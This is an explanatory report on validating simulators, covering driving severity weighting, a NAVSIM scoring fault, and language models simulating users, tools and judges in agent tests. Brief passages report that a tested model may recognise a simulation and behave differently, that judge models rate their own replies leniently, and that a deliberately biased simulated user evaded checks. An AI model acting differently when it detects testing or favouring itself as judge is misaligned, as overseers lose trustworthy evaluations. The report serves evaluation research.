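The engineers could multiply the simulated failure rates by five, but this works for a new policy only if that policy fails for the same reasons as the old ones. Suppose the factor of five arises because simulated objects are less slippery than real ones, and the simulator doesn't model crushing. A fifth policy that rarely drops anything but often crushes soft packaging could then have a simulated failure rate of 2% and a real rate of 30%.

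A safer correction uses real trials of the policy in question:

corrected rate = simulated rate over many runs + average difference (real − simulated) over matched trials.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 74% of 2,000 simulated runs. The engineers also run 100 matched trials, each from the same starting point in simulation and in reality. In 18 of them the policy succeeds only in simulation, and in 4 it succeeds only in reality. The success rate in these trials is therefore 14 points lower in reality than in simulation, and subtracting this difference from 74% gives a corrected success rate of 60%.

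This corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of nearly 10, so the 2,000 simulated runs have added very little. If the simulated and real results had differed in only 4 of the 100 trials, the margin would have been about 4 points. How much real testing a simulator can save therefore depends on how often it agrees with reality in individual trials, which a correlation between the policies' average scores doesn't measure.

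### Failures too rare to count

The robot studies could compare success rates because their policies failed often. A system that is ready for use should rarely fail, so a real test may contain no failures.

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

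After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 such trials, or 1% after 300. To show with the same confidence that a system meets the target of one fatal accident in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours without a fatal accident.

Simulation makes a very large *n* practical, but the bound then applies to the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose a driving system completes a million simulated runs and 300 track runs without a collision. The upper bound on its collision rate is 0.0003% in simulation and 1% on the track. Comparing the two results can't distinguish an accurate simulator from one that underestimates the real rate by a factor of a thousand, because in either case 300 track runs would probably produce no collisions.

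The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs of the same scene with different random seeds give little information about other scenes. In the surgical study, three simulated runs from each of ten starting images helped measure the simulator's randomness, but they covered only ten starting situations.

Engineers can make failures more frequent by choosing harder conditions or testing deliberately weakened systems. If a weakened system hits a dummy in about 20% of track runs, 100 runs are enough to detect the error in a simulator that predicts 4%. This is a good way to find a faulty simulator, but it provides weaker evidence that a simulator is accurate, because the few failures that remain in the finished system may have different causes.

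### The missing evidence from driving

No published study appears to have run several driving systems through the same situations both in a learned simulator and with real cars, then compared how often the systems failed. The nearest evidence is the University of Wisconsin–Madison's six trials with a van and a pedestrian dummy, which did not compare driving systems.

Robot arms are much easier to study than driving systems. Their policies are often public and fail frequently, and a person can put the objects back on the table for the next trial within a minute. Driving companies rarely share their systems, collisions are rare, and nobody can recreate the same traffic for each system.

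Engineers could still test six versions of a driving system on a track, including some with known faults. They would run each version five times in each of 20 situations, using soft dummy vehicles and pedestrians. The 600 runs would show whether the simulator ranks the versions correctly and whether it underestimates collisions for the faulty ones. Even if the best version had no collisions in its 100 runs, its true collision rate in such situations could be as high as 3%.

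The track study also couldn't test the simulator's predictions of how ordinary drivers react, so a company would still have to compare those predictions with public traffic. Publishing the predictions in advance would prevent the company from adjusting the simulator to fit the result.

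## Severity-weighted assessment across operational design domains

Severity weighting counts each failure in proportion to the harm it could lead to, whereas a comparison of overall failure rates counts a scratched bumper as heavily as a death. This weighting belongs to the second half of Gruyer and colleagues' answer to the repeated loop. In that half, engineers assess how severe and how frequent the consequences of a simulator's errors would be.

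US crash statistics show how much severity weighting can matter. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that on urban roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, rear-end collisions made up 34% of all collisions but 5% of fatal ones. Collisions in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist made up 2% of all collisions but 33% of fatal ones. A simulator that never produced this second type could therefore get the total number of collisions almost right and still miss a third of the fatal ones.

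Engineers can score the system under test by weighting each failure according to the harm it would cause. They can also use severity to qualify the simulator, by requiring more accuracy wherever its errors could hide severe harm. Regulators already do a rough version of this when they rate the consequence of a wrong result. The same weights can serve both purposes, but a good score for the system under test is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

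### The formula

Engineers first divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells, such as "dry motorway by day". The severity-weighted score is then

*R* = Σᵢ *eᵢ* Σₛ *wₛ* *rᵢₛ*.

Here *eᵢ* is the exposure share of cell *i*, the fraction of all driving that takes place in it. The weight *wₛ* reflects how bad an event of severity class *s* is, and *rᵢₛ* is the rate of such events in cell *i*, for example per million kilometres. A lower score is better.

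*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* gives a continuous version, which integrates the product of crash probability, consequences and exposure over all scenarios in the ODD. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a version by de Gelder and colleagues that adds controllability, a factor from ISO 26262 that measures how well the people at risk can avoid the harm. This factor is unnecessary in the formula above if *rᵢₛ* counts actual collisions, because that count already excludes avoided ones.

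### Drawing the cells and measuring exposure

The usual starting point for defining cells is the ODD's written description. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, another PRISSMA report, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes an urban shuttle that has to handle light and intense rain, day and night, and free-flowing and congested traffic. Its permitted manoeuvres include crossing junctions and pedestrian crossings. Combining three kinds of weather (dry, light rain and intense rain), two of light, two of traffic and three situations (open road, junction and crossing) would give 36 cells. The report puts roundabouts and U-turns outside the ODD of one trial because the test track had none, so the available test facilities can also determine which cells exist.

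Experts may leave out combinations of conditions they didn't think of when they define an ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, and a new condition belongs to the ODD if it is close enough to the anchors. The method counts how often each condition occurred, but the counts don't affect the ODD's shape. Engineers would therefore have to add exposure shares and severity weights themselves.

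De Gelder and colleagues estimated exposure using data from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* argues that exposure also depends on the automated system. For instance, if an automated car leaves longer gaps than human drivers do, other drivers may cut in front of it more often. Engineers can start with human data, but they should replace it with data from the automated car once they have enough.

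Dividing a domain into small cells also leaves little data in each. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides seven cities into 5,239 map cells and uses 648 Waymo crashes from four metropolitan areas. At the average number of cells per city, those four would have about 3,000 cells, so at least three-quarters of them had no crash. The total distance driven is also uncertain, plausibly between 100 and 130 million miles. Larger cells would contain more crashes but could average a dangerous junction with several safe ones.

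### Where the weights come from

ISO 26262 defines severity classes from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries, as *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) explains. The classes only rank events, so they don't specify how many times worse an S3 event is than an S1 event.

Engineers must also decide which severity class an event belongs to. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis, includes a deliberately cautious rule that assigns S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Schwall and colleagues assigned S0 to three contacts, one real and two simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist touched a stationary Waymo car at low speed. Under the cautious rule, these harmless contacts would have been classified as the most severe events in the dataset.

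Injury-risk curves give a finer measure. Gruyer and colleagues describe curves fitted to US crash data from 2010 to 2015, which predict injury from delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. The curves use logistic regression, so they have the form

*P*(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*Δ*v*)),

where *a* and *b* come from the crash data. With *a* = −5 and *b* = 0.1 per km/h, chosen here only for illustration, the probability of injury is 27% at a delta-V of 40 km/h and 12% at 30 km/h. A simulator that underestimated delta-V by 10 km/h would therefore hide more than half of the injury risk, even if it predicted every collision.

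*EPSM* (2025), a safety metric for perception systems, turns such probabilities into a severity score between 0 and 1. A crash that is more likely than not to be fatal scores 0.8 to 1. One that will probably cause serious but not fatal injuries scores 0.2 to 0.8, and one that will probably cause only moderate injuries, such as simple fractures, scores at most 0.2. The metric also gives the worst case extra weight, so many good detections can't cancel out one dangerous mistake.

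### A worked example

Suppose an ODD has two cells, A for dry roads by day and B for wet roads at night. A minor event has a weight of 1 and a severe event a weight of 100.

| Cell | Exposure share | Minor events per million km | Severe events per million km | Weighted rate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0.1 | 10 + 100 × 0.1 = 20 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| B | 10% | 20 | 1 | 20 + 100 × 1 = 120 | 0.1 × 120 = 12 |

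The score is 18 + 12 = 30.

Suppose the simulator shows only half of the severe events in cell B. The real rate of severe events there is then 2 per million kilometres, which gives a weighted rate of 220 and a contribution of 22. The true score is 40, a third higher than the simulated one.

Over both cells, the simulator gives an unweighted count of 11.19 events per million kilometres, less than 1% below the true figure of 11.29. Engineers who checked the simulator by comparing total events would probably conclude that it was very accurate.

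### Setting the simulator's accuracy by what it could hide

The same numbers show where the simulator needs to be most accurate. Of the 30 points, minor events in A contribute 9, severe events in A 9, minor events in B 2 and severe events in B 10. If the team wants no single error to change the score by more than 1 point, the simulated rate can be wrong by at most 10% for severe events in B, but by up to 50% for minor events in B.

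Checking the stricter requirement directly would take about 380 million kilometres of driving on wet roads at night. Engineers would need about 380 severe events to measure their rate to within 10% with 95% confidence, and these events occur once per million kilometres. Measuring the rate of minor events to within 50% takes only about 15 events, or less than a million kilometres.

Engineers have to check what leads to a severe event, such as how late the car detects a pedestrian, how far it slides and how fast it is moving at impact. They can measure these on a wet track with a dummy, then use an injury-risk curve to work out how accurate the simulated impact speed must be.

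The direction of an error also matters, because a simulator that produces too many severe events wastes engineers' time, while one that produces too few can let a dangerous car pass. A team could therefore allow the simulated rate in B to be 50% too high but only 10% too low. This asymmetric tolerance is better suited to deciding whether to release one car than to comparing two, because the simulator may exaggerate the rate more for one car than for the other.

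Gruyer and colleagues recommend a similar way of distributing auditors' effort. For ordinary scenarios, auditors check a small sample against the developer's documents. When conditions are degraded in these scenarios, they concentrate on the system's fallback behaviour and on the boundary where conditions become degraded. For critical scenarios, the procedure depends on whether the accident is avoidable and how the system should respond.

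### Weights are value judgements

Crash data cannot establish that one severe injury is as bad as 100 minor ones. *EPSM* gives a score of 1 to a crash certain to kill and 0.2 to a crash certain to cause only moderate injuries, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the example used weights of 5 and 1, correcting the simulator's error would raise the score by only 4%, from 11.95 to 12.45, and the team might leave the error uncorrected.

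The choice of weight can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose a second car has half as many severe events as the first in both cells but 50% more minor ones. If severe events have a weight of 100, the second car scores 26 and the first scores 30, so the second is better because lower scores are better. With a weight of 5, the second car scores about 17 and the first scores 12, so the first is better. The two cars tie at a weight of about 58.

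An unweighted count still involves a judgement about severity, because it gives a death and a scratch the same weight. A developer can publish the weights, the unweighted rates for each severity class, and the weight at which the conclusion would change. If the second car scores better at any weight above 58, people who disagree about whether the weight should be 100 or 500 can still agree that it is the better car.

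*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) is unusually open about its weights. Its protocol ranks camera images for safety testing, giving a weight of 0.23 to scenes where a vehicle may hide a pedestrian, 0.19 to night scenes, 0.11 to glare and 0.05 to motion blur. In the paper, these weights summarise an argument about severity, exposure and how easily the perception system could miss something. They are not probabilities and were not learned from data. Glare and blur got lower weights partly because they were rare in the 1,000 images available. Rarity is a poor reason for a low weight when qualifying a simulator, because the simulator's errors are likely to be largest in conditions that its recordings seldom contain.

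Developers can also report each severity class separately, without adding them up. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares Waymo's system with a model of human collision avoidance on both collisions of any severity and collisions with a risk of serious injury. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests an upper limit on the crash rate for each severity class. Keeping the classes separate means that fewer scratches can't compensate for an additional death, but someone still has to choose the limits.

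### Good results in one cell can mask bad ones in another

A weighted total can hide increased danger in one cell. Suppose a software update halves the minor events in cell A but raises the severe events in cell B from 1 to 1.4 per million kilometres. The score improves from 30 to 29.5, although driving on wet roads at night has become much more dangerous.

Limits on each cell prevent this. If no cell may have more than 1.2 severe events per million kilometres, the update fails whatever its total score. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) instead proposes limiting how many events of a given severity or worse each type of scenario may cause per hour of vehicle use. This kind of limit makes rare scenarios look safer because they contribute few events per hour of total driving. Before the update in the example, cell A contributes 0.09 severe events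 per million kilometres of total driving and cell B contributes 0.1, although a kilometre in B is ten times as dangerous.

A developer could meet a limit on each scenario's contribution to the overall harm rate by dividing a scenario in two, since each half would contribute only part of the original rate. A limit on harm per kilometre driven within each scenario is harder to get round and protects people who often walk along wet roads at night. A company may need both limits, because the second doesn't control total harm.

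In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 driving model on 1,996 recorded clips, each with eight kinds of image disturbance, such as fog, darkness and random noise. They measured how much noise the model could tolerate before its average path error rose by 15%, and sorted the larger changes in its planned path into six severity bands.

The model tolerated the strongest noise Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried on clips with a stop signal, but only the next level down on lane-keeping clips. However, when a disturbance changed the model's explanation of what it was doing, the path change fell into the two most severe bands in 11.8% of stop-signal cases and 2.9% of lane-keeping cases. A single noise limit would hide this difference, so they propose two limits for each scenario, one on noise and one on the share of high-severity failures.

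The second limit has a weakness: it depends on the share of failures that are severe, not on how often severe failures occur. This share was lower for junction clips than for stop-signal clips (8.8%), but the model's explanation changed more often on junction clips. Severe path changes were therefore slightly more common across all disturbed junction runs (about 3.1%) than across all disturbed stop-signal runs (about 2.9%). The noise limits are also uncertain, since stop-signal clips tolerated the strongest noise in only 56% of statistical resamples. "Severe" here means a large change in the planned path, and the researchers had no data on whether the car would have hit anything.

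### Severe events are where the data is thinnest

Severity weighting gives the most weight to the events that developers know least about. In 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Schwall and colleagues found 47 contacts, none of them in S2 or S3. Even if every outcome was correctly classified, the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3 S2 or S3 events per million kilometres, three times the rate of severe events in cell A.

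Many of these classifications also came from simulation. When a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise, using engineered models of how other people would have reacted. S1 was the worst class that occurred, and 13 of its 17 contacts were simulated. In the most severe of these, a car turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path, and the simulated Waymo vehicle slowed by 12 miles an hour before impact. The event was close to the boundary between S1 and S2, so a small error in the simulated braking could have changed its class.

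*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which predicts how badly people are hurt in automated-driving crashes, also uses imbalanced data, in which some severity classes have far fewer examples than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no trend in the number of automated-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, but a slight rise after weighting them by severity. The rise was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.078), and it depended heavily on the 4% of incidents that analysts rated worse than minor. The ratings were subjective and concerned national security more than injury.

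Learned simulators are also limited by training recordings that contain few crashes. The one robot study that compared rule violations in simulation and reality found almost no correlation between them. An unweighted count gives severe events so little influence that errors in them go unnoticed.

Engineers can show the uncertainty by entering the upper confidence limit in the formula instead of the best estimate. Suppose the team has driven a million real kilometres in cell B without a severe event. The best estimate is then zero, which would give a score of 20. The 95% upper limit is about 3 per million kilometres, so severe events in B could contribute up to 0.1 × 100 × 3 = 30 points, as much as the whole original score. Using the upper limit therefore gives the team a strong reason to run its next tests on wet roads at night.

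### Use in conditions the simulator never covered

If a company puts the same car into service in a new city where wet night driving makes up 40% of the distance, the simulated score doubles from 30 to 60, although none of the rates has changed. The simulator's error in cell B grows with the exposure, from 10 points to 40. The company can calculate the new score easily, but it should also check whether the simulator is still accurate enough for the new city.

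The formula does not show whether the new city has a cell that the simulator has never covered, such as snow. If engineers leave the cell out, they treat its risk as zero, and if they give it the average rate of the other cells, they assume that snow is no more dangerous than the roads they have already tested. The company should report the uncovered share of exposure separately and keep the car off the road in snow until it has other evidence.

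Engineers could find the uncovered share by applying Christensen and colleagues' method to the simulator's training recordings and measuring how much of the new city's driving falls outside the conditions those recordings cover. The method doesn't use a neural network to detect unfamiliar conditions, because the network would need its own training, assurance and ODD, which would restart the loop. But the method describes conditions with a list of numbers, such as speed or visibility, so it would miss a difference that nobody had listed, such as an unfamiliar design of tram.

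### A fault in NAVSIM's scoring path

Weights can't help if the software that counts the failures is wrong. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, audited one scoring mode of the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2.2. Its scoring works as follows:

1. The driving system proposes a short path.
2. The software calculates the speeds and steering needed to follow the path and simulates the car's motion. It does the same for the path that the human driver really took.
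3. It checks both for faults such as collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and leaving the lane.
4. If the human's path fails a check, the software gives the tested system a pass on that check. This avoids penalising a system for something the human driver also did.

In the set-up Wei and colleagues audited, a numerical routine in step 2 gave impossible results. In one case it calculated a starting speed of −491 metres per second, when the correct value was about 12.5. The simulated cars ended kilometres off the road. The human's path went through the same routine, so it failed the road and lane checks too. Step 4 therefore turned almost all of the tested systems' failures on these checks into passes.

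To see the effect on rankings, the researchers scored two simple drivers that receive no information about other road users. One, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead, and the other follows the route on a map. They compared these with the recorded human driver and two planners that account for traffic, DiffusionDrive and PDM-Closed, on about 12,000 test situations.

| Driver | Score with the fault | Score with the faulty step bypassed |
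|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Route follower that ignores traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

With the fault, both drivers that ignored traffic scored higher than the human. Ignore-All failed the collision check less often than the human (4.9% against 10.7%), probably because a simulated car that flies off the road is no longer near traffic. Reweighting the component scores would not have corrected the ranking. In 574 situations where the car was closing on a vehicle just ahead, no weighting put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All.

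Three tests confirmed the cause. With the rule in step 4 switched off, the scores of Ignore-All, the human and PDM-Closed fell almost to zero, which exposed the fault. With the rule kept and only the numerical routine replaced, the human again beat Ignore-All on a smaller set of 450 situations. The unchanged scoring code also worked properly with different versions of two software libraries.

The audit covers one scoring mode on one type of computer, and it doesn't show that any published leaderboard is wrong. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell how many published results the fault affected, because developers rarely report which library versions they used. The faulty routine was ordinary numerical code with no learned parts, so scoring can produce wrong verdicts even when it doesn't use AI.

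Wei and colleagues recommend that developers report their software versions, check for physically impossible speeds, and state how often the scoring rules turned a failure into a pass. They also recommend testing drivers that ignore traffic. A team using severity weights could run such a driver in every cell of the ODD. If a driver that can't detect pedestrians causes severe events no more often than the real system in a cell full of pedestrian crossings, the team shouldn't use that cell's results until it knows why.

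## Language models simulating people and tools to test AI agents

To test an AI system that works through conversation, developers need simulated people. They usually instruct a language model to play a customer, a patient or another user. A second model is the system under test, and a third often judges the conversation. These tests are cheap to run and repeat, but several studies have found that AI systems perform differently with real people.

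### A test with a simulated customer

A widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, τ-bench (tau-bench), has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A single test has these steps, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe in *Lost in Simulation* (2026):

1. A language model receives a written instruction to play a customer with a particular goal, such as returning a delivered order.
2. The simulated customer writes a message to the agent under test.
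3. The agent looks up or changes records in a database, following the shop's written policies, and replies.
4. The two exchange messages until the conversation ends.
5. A program checks whether the database has reached the expected state and whether the agent's replies contain the required information.

Engineers wrote the database, its tools and the scoring rule as ordinary code, so the customer is the only learned part of this simulator. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for the other parts too. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, generated the software tools' responses, and judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Simulating the tools let the researchers include some that have no existing interface for agents, such as traffic control. They tested agents in 132 scenarios, some with malicious users, and found safety risks in 62% of cases.

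### Why the loop is tight

The models that play the customer, the agent and the judge were usually trained on much of the same public text, and sometimes they are the same model. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini plays both the user and the assistant, then rates how faithfully the simulated user behaves.

Shared training can hide misunderstandings. Some people say "next Friday" when they mean the coming Friday, and others mean the one after. If the agent, the simulated customer and the judge all assume the coming Friday, the agent books the flight that the simulated customer wanted and the judge finds nothing wrong. A real customer who meant the later date would get a ticket for the wrong date.

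Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. It was 67.8% when GPT-4o played both parts, so using the same model for both doesn't necessarily raise the score.

A simulated user may favour a particular agent. In an experiment described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately introduced this fault by making the simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. The agents' scores and ranks changed, but three separate suites of checks for user simulators all missed the fault. A company that uses its own model to simulate users when comparing its agent with a competitor's would want to rule this out.

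Engineers can check a simulated car's motion against physics, but no equation predicts what a customer will say, so they have to compare a simulated customer with data from people. Suitable data can be hard to get. For example, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors playing patients because privacy rules often restrict access to real consultations.

Simulated tools are easier to check than simulated people. A real booking system gives a definite response to each request, so engineers can send the same requests to the real and simulated systems and compare the responses. They can't do this for a tool that exists only in the simulation.

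### Realism, judge accuracy and results with real people

Researchers have validated these simulations in three ways. They have asked people whether the simulated users seem realistic, compared the judge's scores with people's scores for the same conversations, and had real people use the same AI systems to compare the results. Only the last method tests whether a verdict reached in simulation holds for real users.

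Realism still matters, partly because a tested model may recognise a simulation and behave differently than it would with real people. But a simulated patient that sounds convincing can produce misleading test results. If it describes every symptom, the chatbot may give it good advice, and the judge may correctly score that advice as good, but real patients who forget to mention a symptom may get bad advice.

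In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users with mental-health problems. They created 30 users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six intents, such as seeking permission for a risky action. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot, 810 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the chatbots.

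*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates participants for AI interviewers, which ask people open-ended questions for market or social research. Each participant has a short biography, 200 invented memories, and settings for six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share sensitive information. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with random errors that depend on how good the participant's memory is. A language model then writes the answer.

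The researchers tested five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. They used 30 simulated participants per topic, then repeated all 15 studies with 450 real people.

| Study | Realism of simulated users | Accuracy of the judge | Agreement with results from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Kim and colleagues | Believable in 92% of 100 conversations | 90% accurate on 100 conversations | Not tested |
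| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 4.15 out of 5, rated by 27 doctors | Correlation of 0.49 with doctors' ratings | Not tested |
| Ivey and colleagues | 3.51 out of 4, compared with 3.34 for real participants | Agreement of 0.60 to 0.80 with experts on five measures, where 1 is perfect | Average correlation of 0.86 over 12 measures |

HAICOSYSTEM also found that 94% of the sampled conversations had no critical errors in the simulated tools. The paper cautions against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

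### What the doctors' ratings support

In the mental-health audit, doctors rated 375 exchanges, each consisting of one message from the simulated user and the chatbot's reply. They considered 1% of the simulated users' messages clearly artificial. The doctors saw each exchange on its own, so their ratings don't measure whether the simulated users stayed believable for ten turns. Ten of the 27 doctors stated a specialty or type of practice, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

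The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the doctors' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, though the doctors' ratings were too inconsistent to be a strong standard. The judge agreed more closely with a psychiatrist on the research team who rated 270 whole conversations (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

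The loop can also complicate an audit's results. In the same audit, which Claude models ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the best score of the nine chatbots, 1.02 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). When GPT-5 played the users and judged instead, the score rose to 1.9. That is still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but the runner-up's score came from the original audit, so different models judged the two chatbots.

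In a separate check, Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models judge the conversations. Each model gave its own replies lower scores for concerning behaviour than the other judges did. The team found no general leniency towards other models from the same company. A developer can avoid a model's bias towards its own replies by never letting it judge them.

The audit can't show how often chatbots harm people because it has no results from real users. The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, and a conversation could end once a failure occurred. They call their results a "risk floor", but that term fits the kinds of failure chatbots are capable of better than it fits how often real users encounter them.

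### Agreement in AI interviews

InterviewPlayground has the best evidence of agreement with real people. Correlations between its simulated studies and human studies were at least 0.74 on 10 of the 12 measures, including how much relevant material the interviewers obtained and how many leading questions they asked. The correlations were lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). The 95% confidence interval for comfort is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.85, because there were only 15 pairs of studies.

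The two weaker measures are also the only ones that real participants rated themselves. For most of the others, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored both the human and the simulated transcripts. If it made the same errors on both, those errors could have raised the correlations. But the lower correlations on the self-rated measures don't prove that this happened, because people's ratings of their own experience are also harder to predict.

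Gemini 3.1 Pro also played the participants in the main comparison, but this doesn't seem to explain the agreement. When Ivey and colleagues used other models as participants, even a very small one with 4 billion parameters reached an average correlation of 0.83.

The comparison was only partly a prediction, because the researchers used surveys from the same human studies to set the mix of traits among the simulated participants, though they had finished the rest of the design beforehand. For a new topic, a team would have to estimate the mix from other data, and the agreement might be weaker.

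The transcripts show one reason comfort was hard to predict. Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to tell the interviewer, which then moved on. Real participants often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards, so the interviewer had no reason to stop probing. Even if each simulated answer seemed realistic, the simulation could make the interviewer look more considerate than it is.

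### Simulated customers who are too easy to help

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people recruited to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most general-purpose models played the customer, at up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

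The study also compared the automated judges with people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again, but slightly underestimated how often the agent completed the task. The program that checks the database also often disagreed with people. Of the conversations it marked as failed, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. People aren't always right about this, since a customer may leave satisfied without noticing a wrong entry in the database.

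These 451 people were also role-playing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decline the goal in its instructions, and that earlier comparisons used role-players instead of real customers. A shopper spending their own money might lose patience and leave, which tests with simulated users or role-players would not include.

### Different errors for different people

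Seshadri and colleagues compared an agent's success on 18 retail tasks in simulation with its success in conversations with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. In conversations with Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Because the simulation underestimated success on the first group and overestimated it on the second, no single correction factor could fix both errors.

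Chance explains part of this. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time, then seem to do better with people. But chance in the simulated runs can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same runs. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator that produces one success rate can't be right for both groups.

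The simulation could also lead engineers to fix the wrong problem. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the failures with people. Most of the failures with people came from the user, for example through a misunderstanding. Improving how the agent handles misunderstandings might therefore help real customers more than reducing its own errors.

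In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in ten written medical scenarios and what to do about it. When three language models were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group that used other sources.

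The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated patients. The models scored higher with the simulated patients than with people. The simulated results varied less than the human results and correlated only weakly with them.

Judging by the human transcripts, a simulated patient would sometimes have to leave out important information and overlook good advice. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message lacked information that the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, roughly twice as often as people included one in their final answers. These were older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), so newer ones may ask better questions, but a simulator would still have to predict how patients answer them.

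### Close comparisons and better simulated users

A simulated test may rank agents well overall but be unreliable for close comparisons. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a simulated test's ranking of 25 agents with a ranking based on a reward that software could check, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. But the test couldn't reliably separate agents of nearly equal quality, which companies often need to do when deciding whether to release an update. The test's satisfaction score was also unrelated to whether agents completed their tasks.

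Asking a model to act more like a person doesn't necessarily make it a better simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

Developers can instead train a model on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants appear to perform substantially worse with such models, and attributes this to weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specialised user models, but attribute them to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A lower score can therefore come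 from a more realistic simulated user or a worse one, and researchers need results from real people to tell which.

### An operating domain for conversation

The operational design domain of a driverless car lists roads, weather and speeds. The equivalent for a conversational system would have to cover its users, their languages and dialects, what they may ask for, and which tools and records the system can use.

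τ-bench has part of this in writing. Its policies set out what the agent may do, and its database determines which orders or flights exist. But neither describes the customers, so a team could test every policy without testing the dialects in which the agent does worst. InterviewPlayground is more specific about people, with a guide to each interview's topics and a defined group of participants. It leaves out hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments, so its results don't apply to them.

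A general-purpose chatbot is harder to limit because users can raise any subject. The mental-health audit's grid of vulnerabilities and intents categorizes some of the possible conversations, but it is a test plan, not a developer's declared limit. The grid also gives all 30 kinds of user equal weight, so to estimate the overall risk, a developer would need to know how much of the chatbot's actual use comes from each kind.

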